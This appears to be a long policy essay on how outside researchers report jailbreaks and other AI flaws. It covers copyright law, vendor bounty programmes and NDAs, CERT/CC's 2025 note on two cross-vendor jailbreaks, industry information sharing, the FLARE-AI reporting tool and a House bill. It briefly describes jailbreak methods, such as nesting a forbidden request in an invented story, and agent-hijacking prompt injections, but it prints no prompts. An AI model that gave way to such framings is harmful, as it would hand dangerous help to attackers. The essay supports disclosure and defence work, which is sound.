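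Perlmutter also examined the claim that fear of section 1201 was deterring researchers. One team had cut back its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. But the team had not said that it would have evaded the suspensions if the law had allowed it. Perlmutter found no specific example of a project abandoned because of section 1201, and she listed several studies, including the suffix attack and an early fine-tuning attack, that had gone ahead on commercial services without apparent trouble. She also cited Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

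Her criticism of the evidence was fair regarding section 1201. But published studies are a poor guide to how many researchers gave up, because abandoned projects don't produce papers.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed with Perlmutter on one point, arguing that using a jailbreak to make a model reveal its system prompt would be circumvention because the vendor had trained the model not to disclose it. It supported an exemption, and asked the Office to at least interpret the existing security research exemption as covering some of this work. Perlmutter declined, noting that the existing exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's operator, which an uninvited tester does not have.

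Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the research: "it simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The refusal may have helped researchers more than it hurt them. If a vendor accuses a tester under section 1201, the tester can now cite the Office's analysis, and Perlmutter worried that an exemption would have wrongly implied that everyone outside it was breaking the law. But she based that analysis on what she called a limited record, and a court could disagree. The analysis also doesn't affect the hacking law or a vendor's right to close accounts. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to try again in the next round, due to end in 2027, if they could show that section 1201 was hampering them.

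### From protection to reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors from 24 organisations, renewed the request for legal protection and added a plan for handling flaws after they are found. The organisations included Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and the institute that houses CERT/CC. The authors' participation showed that the campaign had support beyond universities, though it did not commit their employers to anything.

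The first of the paper's three proposals is a standard report form for AI flaws, with a checklist for testers. The second is that vendors should set up a dedicated programme for flaw reports, covering safety as well as security, and protect testers who follow its rules. Longpre and Appel, who summarised the paper, criticise companies that offer only an email address. They want a system that lets people report anonymously and stay in touch with the vendor while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. Anonymity would be particularly useful to a tester who had broken the terms of service and did not know how the vendor would react.

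The proposed legal promise is also simpler than the 2024 one. A vendor should not take legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke its rules for researchers. A company that doubted a tester's motives would need evidence of a breach, whereas Anthropic and Meta had reserved the right to decide for themselves.

The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to everyone who could help fix a flaw, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would set the embargo for sensitive flaws, handle requests for more time and eventually inform the public. *FLARE-AI* later developed the idea of a common reporting system.

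### What companies and governments have promised

Support for a safe harbor has spread faster than written promises from developers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor a year earlier, and it appears to cover at least some research on jailbreaks. But OpenAI's account rules still forbid attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so testers depend on the staff who enforce those rules to recognise their work as research.

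The safe harbor policy that IBM (2025) issued the same month defines good-faith research in nearly the same words as the Justice Department, as the testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who gets an IBM model to produce hate speech cannot tell from this definition whether the policy applies. Companies also decide separately which findings their bug bounties will pay for, and a jailbreak that earns no reward may or may not have legal protection.

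HackerOne (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty with a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt this standard statement authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise the testers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it built on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbor for security research. The new statement also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, so it comes much closer to what the open letter requested. HackerOne keeps the two statements separate, and a company that has adopted only the older one has not necessarily protected people who test its AI. HackerOne cannot authorise tests of another company's model, so researchers still have to check whether the vendor has adopted the AI statement.

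The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing" to the authorities, but this wording does not oblige them to let outsiders test the models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, with some exceptions. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow rules on, for example, user data and disclosure.

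This combines the two promises of 2024, but for a smaller group. The company selects the evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes. A student with an ordinary paid account who comes across a jailbreak has not been selected, and depends on the vendor's own policy.

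## What vendors accept: disclosure policies and jailbreak bounties

Yangheran Piao, Daniel Woods and Jingjie Li of the University of Edinburgh examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They found that 96 vendors (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned flaws specific to AI.

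### The policies of 264 companies

The researchers drew their sample from product listings by the market research company Gartner, which sorts products into categories such as AI code assistants and generative AI models. They used nine of these categories and counted each company once. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and many smaller firms, but leaves out businesses that only put another company's chatbot on their website.

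For each company, the researchers searched the main bug bounty platforms, search engines and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites state where to send security reports. They may have missed a few policies, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed the same ones. About 40 per cent of the 264 companies ran a bug bounty. Another 16 per cent had rules for reporting flaws but paid nothing, and 21 companies gave only an email address or a similar contact.

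Piao and colleagues then divided the passages about AI in the 48 policies into 422 units and assigned each to a theme, such as a type of flaw or a reason for excluding it. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 units. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher coded the rest.

The table shows how often the policies that addressed a type of flaw accepted reports of it.

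| Type of flaw | Times mentioned | Times in scope | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |

These percentages count only the companies that mentioned the flaw. The 90 per cent for model extraction, such as the theft of a model's last layer, therefore represents about 9 of the 264 companies, and the 27 per cent for jailbreaks represents 3. One more policy accepting jailbreaks would have raised their share to 36 per cent, so the exact figures matter less than the large gap between the two.

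One likely reason for the gap is that model extraction threatens the vendor's own property, while jailbreaks mostly endanger other people. Google said it accepts reports of model extraction because models "often include sensitive intellectual property". Vendors gave other reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for the system, and five said testers could not reproduce the results reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch such flaws directly.

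Some of these objections are reasonable, but the exclusions cover many of the failures that are publicly reported. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of about 320 reported incidents involving the 264 vendors in the sample, but only 5 per cent of those vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they probably overrepresent the kinds of failure that journalists like to write about.

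Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three profiles.

| Profile | Companies | Share of all 264 | Treatment of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | The company explains how to report them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | The company accepts flaw reports but does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The company refuses them or has no channel for any report |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, because 96 of those 103 companies had no reporting channel and only 7 expressly refused reports about AI. Companies whose policies don't mention AI flaws don't necessarily refuse reports about them either. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy but had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Proactive companies, a group that includes Google and OpenAI, may still reject jailbreaks. At the time, OpenAI sent reports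 about its models' behaviour to a separate channel that paid nothing.

Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to protect testers, with 67 per cent containing some form of safe harbor, compared with 18 per cent of other policies. They were about twice as likely to commit the company to a response time (65 per cent, compared with 31 per cent). The study did not test whether companies kept either promise.

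### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay for

The study covers public documents up to August 2025, so it could not examine private bounties. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks mainly through private programmes.

Anthropic was the first to offer a jailbreak bounty, in August 2024. No technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a model protected by its Constitutional Classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. It counted 183 experts who took part, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic dares you to jailbreak its new AI model*. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for about a week. The prizes were $10,000 for the first person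 to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, according to JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system*.

In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Testing before release gives the vendor time to fix flaws before customers can exploit them.

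OpenAI followed in July 2025, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers (OpenAI, 2025). It repeated the offer for GPT-5 a month later and reduced the number of questions to five for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That round covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's programming tool, and testing lasted three months, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

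Both companies have since made their programmes permanent. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, with those that OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July and still displayed in late October.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge |
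| Highest reward | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Grading | A sliding scale, using an internal rubric | A set challenge, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion |
| Secrecy | NDA | NDA |

A prompt passes OpenAI's test only if it gets answers to all the questions. Somebody still has to decide whether each answer is good enough to count, but the result looks easier to judge than in Anthropic's program. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, by its "sole criteria and discretion". It also gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers, and express permission to attack it.

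In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes, the vendor decides whether the public learns of a successful attack. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or any details about the classifiers. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA is similarly broad and covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

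The published results are sparse. For Anthropic's classifiers, the best figures are the 183 participants in the first bounty, the UK AISI's count of one full success in more than 3,700 hours, and the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak on Fable 5. When OpenAI made its programme permanent, it did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. Even if nobody had won, that would mean little without the number of hours, because the safeguards could be strong or there could have been few serious attempts.

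The AISI's count also gives a rough idea of what the work pays. If a universal jailbreak still took 3,700 hours on average, Anthropic's maximum reward would come to about $9 an hour, though a gifted tester may need far less time and a novice may never succeed. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it to criminals. Anthropic has outside firms watch black markets and public forums for signs of jailbreaks, and it lists the bounty as another defence.

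### Jailbreaks outside the private programmes

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It pays for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability, such as prompt injections that take over a browsing agent and make it reveal a user's data. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) quotes the company as saying that jailbreaks are "out of scope for this program" and that it handles certain kinds of jailbreak in private campaigns.

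This exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix it. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are also mild. They make the model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported. A tester with a serious jailbreak for writing malware would still need an exception to get paid, because the private programme covers only biology.

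OpenAI also requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to check but measures danger poorly. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, but a criminal who tried it on ten users would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI treats people who find ordinary security flaws better than it treats winners of its biology bounty, who get less money and, unless OpenAI agrees, no public credit. In November 2026 it raised its rewards for security vulnerabilities to as much as $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Pogorelec mentions no changes for jailbreaks. Under a policy adopted a year earlier, OpenAI also publishes entries in the CVE catalogue for technical vulnerabilities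 that outsiders report, and wants to credit the researchers (OpenAI, 2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models from the security programme but invites people outside its bounty to report jailbreaks by email. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or public forums, provided they elicit information about biological threats. Such jailbreaks are urgent because attackers can already copy them.

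### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

In July 2025 Google's bounty for abuse risks covered prompt attacks, training-data extraction and model theft, but not jailbreaks, according to a comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI vendors on safety. The comparison lists no jailbreak bounty at Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu.

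Piao and colleagues quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully mitigating the problem "may be completely infeasible". The company has also argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because a repair "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asks users to report bad answers through the product instead.

The first argument makes sense if bounties are meant to protect customers from one another, but it fails for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because someone who learns how to make a weapon may harm people who have never used Gemini. The second argument is probably correct about complete repairs, but Anthropic, which also doubts that full robustness is possible, still pays for jailbreaks.

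A company the size of Google might reasonably fear thousands of reports about trivial jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with this by paying only for universal jailbreaks on one dangerous subject and by choosing who can take part. Google's objections are therefore a better argument for a narrow bounty than for no bounty.

The reporting buttons in Google's product are a weak way to report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, tried them for an essay in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They could mark an answer as unsafe or complain that it was illegal, but neither form let them describe the method behind it. The forms may help Google count bad answers, but an engineer who has to block a jailbreak needs to know how it works. They received no acknowledgement when they marked an answer as unsafe, and the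 legal form warned that Google might take no action.

### What testers complain about

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mostly criticise the industry as a whole. Both have a stake in the subject. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for OpenAI and other vendors, so Gleave knows the process firsthand, and his organisation might get more work if vendors relied more on outside testers. It also needs the vendors' cooperation, which gives him a reason to be polite. He writes that even with his contacts, the experience is uneven. Vendors listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

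The essay's main complaint is that the NDAs last indefinitely. A tester who joins a bounty may never be able to warn a government or publish the finding, even after the vendor has fixed the flaw. It is also unclear whether the tester may tell a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without being paid. Some testers avoid the NDAs by publishing their jailbreaks on X, which benefits them and any criminals who read the post but is worse for everyone else.

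Their second complaint is that vendors grade the severity of each report themselves, under rules that testers cannot see. Vendors have a motive to grade strictly because they like to advertise that outsiders failed to break their models. Neither Barton-Cooper nor Gleave shows that a vendor has deliberately marked down a valid report, though unpublished rules would make this hard to prove. They propose that vendors publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply and let an independent specialist hear appeals.

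A vendor could reasonably object to publishing the correct answers in a rubric for biological weapons, because they would be a guide to making the weapons. But it could keep those answers secret and still publish its general criteria, such as how many questions a jailbreak must answer, how complete the answers must be and what each level earns.

Other reports get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of xAI, the vendor of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. He enclosed screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of massive destruction. He received only an automatic reply. xAI may have acted on the message without telling him, but a tester who hears nothing cannot know whether to write again, approach a government or wait.

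The essay claims that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to safely report a jailbreak about biological or chemical weapons. This is overstated for Anthropic, whose policy invites such reports by email. The invitation may make little difference in practice, though, since the team behind the coded-message jailbreaks got no meaningful response through Anthropic's official route.

### Liability as a reason for silence

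Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some vendors prefer not to know about their models' weaknesses. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting the risks of its models because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a jailbroken model helped somebody carry out an attack, the victims' lawyers could use a reply confirming the tester's findings to show that the vendor had known of the weakness.

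The essay cites OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that vendors worry about lawsuits. OpenAI retreated from this position after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The episode shows that liability mattered to OpenAI, but not that OpenAI, xAI or anyone else left a report unanswered because of it. A small or badly organised safety team would explain the silence just as well.

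The incentive is also less simple than the essay suggests. A report in a vendor's inbox is already a record, and the sender has a copy. A court might think worse of a vendor that ignored a detailed warning than of one that investigated it. Fear of liability seems more likely to stop a vendor from opening a reporting channel, or from writing down its assessment of a report, than from sending a short reply.

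### How much secrecy an embargo could replace

Vendors have good reasons for some of their secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous until they block it, and the worst outcome here is much more serious than a stolen password. Participants also see material that stays dangerous even after the vendor fixes the model, such as instructions for making a pathogen. A leaked set of test questions would reveal which knowledge the vendor considers most harmful, and the vendor would have to write a new set. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential.

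Testers should keep the questions and answers secret permanently, because a time-limited embargo would not protect them. An embargo would mostly be enough for the jailbreak itself, which is much less useful to attackers once the vendor has blocked it. Reworded versions may still work, however, and other vendors' models may still be vulnerable. After the embargo, testers could publish the general type of attack and still withhold the wording, though someone might rebuild the attack from the description.

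The remaining information is almost harmless. An attacker learns very little from knowing that someone found a universal jailbreak in March, that the vendor graded it as severe and that the repair took 40 days. Customers, governments and competitors would learn a good deal from these facts, yet the NDAs cover them as strictly as the jailbreak itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and inform governments and other affected vendors at any time. They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to manage these embargoes.

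Anthropic already sets a time limit when it reports vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software using its models. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that, from January 2027, the company will publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It will publish less serious ones after 45 days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait another 30 days before releasing the full technical details. It does not generally apply this policy to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic.

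Anthropic says it made the change because the old deadlines were based on the assumption that people fixed software slowly and that nobody else was likely to discover the same bug soon. As models improve, the company now sees others find the same vulnerabilities more often. The argument seems to apply to jailbreaks too. Research by one of the essay's two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. If attackers can find a jailbreak that easily, an NDA hides it mainly from the public and other vendors.

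Jailbreaks are generally harder to repair than software bugs, which could justify a longer delay. But Anthropic's software policy already allows for hard cases. If a repair requires a change to an internet standard, for example, the company agrees on a timetable with the vendor. It could also agree on a timetable for a jailbreak that requires a new classifier. It has already accepted coordinated publication for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone may report without an NDA.

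A 90-day embargo, which Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI in 2023, would be a cautious starting point. If a tester had reported a universal jailbreak on 29 July 2025, the day testing began in OpenAI's first biology bounty, the embargo would have ended on 27 October. Under the bounty's NDA, that tester would still need OpenAI's permission to say that the jailbreak existed.

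## Flaws shared by many vendors: CERT/CC's 2025 note and FLARE-AI

An NDA with one vendor may also prevent a tester from warning its competitors, although the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Even without an NDA, reporting such a flaw takes a lot of paperwork. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a responsible researcher might want to report it to a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. A coordinator can take over this work, as CERT/CC did in spring 2025 for two jailbreaks that worked on many of the best-known chatbots.

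### Two jailbreaks on eight services

David Kuzsmar reported a jailbreak he named Inception, which places a forbidden request inside an invented story. Jacob Liddle reported another, which starts by asking the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC described both in vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025. Inception worked on eight services, and Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost exactly the same wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems.

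The table shows when CERT/CC notified each vendor and what response it recorded.

| Vendor | Service | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
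| Meta | Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

Five vendors had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days' notice, but X had less than three weeks. CERT/CC did not explain why it notified some vendors later. It may have learned only during its work that Meta AI and Grok were vulnerable, or needed time to find the right contact. Microsoft has no entry, so readers cannot tell whether anyone warned it.

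DeepSeek replied after three weeks that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example DeepSeek received, so no information had leaked. It considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the main text of the same note includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The label suits software, which either contains the faulty code or doesn't, but here it makes DeepSeek look like the safest of the seven vendors when it was just the only one that had sent a statement. That may be why The Hacker News left DeepSeek out of its list of vulnerable services when it covered the note the following week.

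The note is also unclear about repairs. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but in the entries for the other six vendors, it wrote that it had received no statement. Some of them may have replied informally and not wanted to be quoted. CERT/CC did not name any vendor that had made a repair or report any repeat tests, so customers could not find out whether a particular chatbot was still vulnerable.

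CERT/CC sensibly withheld the prompts, but it also left out the success rates and model versions. Those details would have given attackers little help, and without them nobody can check whether a vendor has since improved. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", which may help explain the vendors' silence. It was more concerned that a single method worked on so many services, and that criminals could hide their activity behind a legitimate chatbot.

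### Warnings between competitors

Vendors' own researchers also find flaws that affect competitors' models, and they can warn those competitors directly. In 2024 Anthropic and Microsoft each briefed other developers about a jailbreak before publishing it. Such a briefing probably gets more attention than a stranger's email, and it limits how many people know about the flaw. However, the company that found the flaw decides whom to warn, and may leave out a small or foreign developer. Outsiders also have to rely on that company's account of whom it warned and when.

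Some vendors have made this exchange more formal. On 28 March 2025, while CERT/CC's embargo on the two jailbreaks was still running, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement on sharing information about risks from advanced AI. All members of the Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, signed the voluntary agreement. It covers flaws in models, threats from attackers and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples.

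The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of these are among the eight vendors in CERT/CC's note. The other three vendors, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X, are not members, so they would not have received a warning that circulated only within the Forum.

About a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum said its arrangements protected members' intellectual property and kept their exchanges within antitrust law. It planned to try sharing with companies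 outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

The update does not report how many flaws the members shared, which companies contributed or whether anyone repaired a model faster as a result. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum would enforce it. In a May 2026 paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still saw a need for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage companies to share.

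The most specific report of the agreement's use comes from a business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to exchange methods of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the vendors' disclosure policies, which accept reports of model theft far more readily than reports of jailbreaks. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the channel heavily for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it. A yearly count of shared jailbreaks would give attackers no useful information.

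### What FLARE-AI's developers found

Independent researchers cannot use the Forum's channel, and many don't know about CERT/CC. FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool meant to help them send one form to several recipients. It comes from researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and other institutions, with contributors from CERT/CC's parent institute and Google. It follows the 2025 paper that proposed a central body for coordinating reports.

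Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. OpenAI had two, Anthropic and Google had one each, and the other eight belonged to security organisations such as CERT/CC and to public databases of AI failures. The researchers identified five problems and designed a response to each.

| Problem | Example from the survey | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
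| Researchers can't find the right channel or learn its rules | Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports | A guide to 15 reporting systems |
| Recipients define reportable flaws differently | Google describes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme | A form that accepts every kind of flaw |
| Forms ask for different information and miss useful details | The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and most don't ask separately for the model's version | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
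| Reports rarely reach other affected companies | The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One report that can go to many recipients |
| Reporters get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Directions to the authorities instead of an upload |

The missing details can slow a repair considerably. A customer may use Claude on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product, and each may run a different version with different settings. An engineer who knows only that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer may be unable to reproduce it. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients told the researchers that this was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

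Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and 14 were academics. The rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bug bounty companies and other groups. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough information to act on. Some security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and complained about unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. Most of the organisations were North American or European, so the form may suit researchers elsewhere less well.

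### The path of one report

The invented doctoral student in the first section, whose framing worked on two companies' chatbots, could have used FLARE-AI to prepare a single report for both. The form would start with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw had already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. She would answer no, yes and no, and the yes would bring up questions about possible attackers. If she had answered yes to the third question, FLARE-AI would have shown her which authorities to contact and would not have accepted the material.

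She would then have to complete six fields and could add details such as her success rates. The form has eight steps but shows only the questions that apply to her case. It produces a report in a standard format that both people and computers can read. She could download the report and send it herself, without giving her name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. She could also have the system send it to vendors, coordinators and databases that she chooses from a list it suggests based on her answers.

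If she chose CERT/CC, her report would go to VINCE, its platform for coordinating software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and a related team for AI security incidents review these reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised FLARE-AI, said they could also issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. It is doubtful that a jailbreak would get a CVE number, given the old dispute over what counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC used its own numbers to identify the two jailbreaks in VU#667211.

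Much of this was still a plan when the developers released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called the system a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave users a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. The student would probably have had to send some copies herself, but she would not have had to find out who should get one or write each report from scratch.

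The academic paper makes the system sound more complete, describing automatic delivery to a selection of "dozens of AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases, and coordinators". Later in July, Carnegie Mellon listed VINCE among the channels that FLARE-AI connects to, though McIlvenny still spoke of the benefits in the future tense. In August, AI Frontiers described the project as early-stage and dependent on vendors' willingness to take part. The developers have left future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

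### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI delivers reports but does not judge whether they are valid or ensure that anyone acts on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade the jailbreaks on a scale that all the leading vendors had helped to write, and outside specialists would examine dangerous answers that seemed to meet the criteria.

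The clearinghouse would then notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. It could also host shared data for training classifiers, so that vendors could learn from each other's repairs. After the embargo, it would pay the finder from a fund that vendors contributed to and help them publish the work. It would also publish how often people jailbroke each model, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the repairs took.

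CERT/CC already does some of this. The main additions are the grading, the payments and the published figures, which would have answered most of the questions that VU#667211 left open. The clearinghouse would depend on money from the companies whose failures it graded, so a vendor that disliked its grades could threaten to stop paying. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce this pressure, as would some public money.

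*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an executive order signed by President Trump told federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. This clearinghouse is separate from the jailbreak clearinghouse, which nobody has yet built. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could pass reports to the government's clearinghouse.

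### The bill for a national flaw database

Congress has considered a public database for the same kinds of flaws. Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives with two colleagues on 18 June 2026. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary reporting programme. NIST would work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one, and could let a university or research institution run the database.

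The bill's most useful feature may be its definition of a flaw, which repeats the one in the FLARE-AI paper almost word for word. A jailbreak would therefore count even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Under the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would also support ways of measuring severity and norms for when to make a flaw public, and would have three years to report the results to Congress. The text does not specify a funding amount, require vendors to answer reports or give testers legal protection.

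The House Science Committee says it approved the bill without opposition. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the session to 25 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills the committee had cleared that summer had reached the House floor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, said the pieces of his wider AI package could be combined into a single bill for a vote in December.

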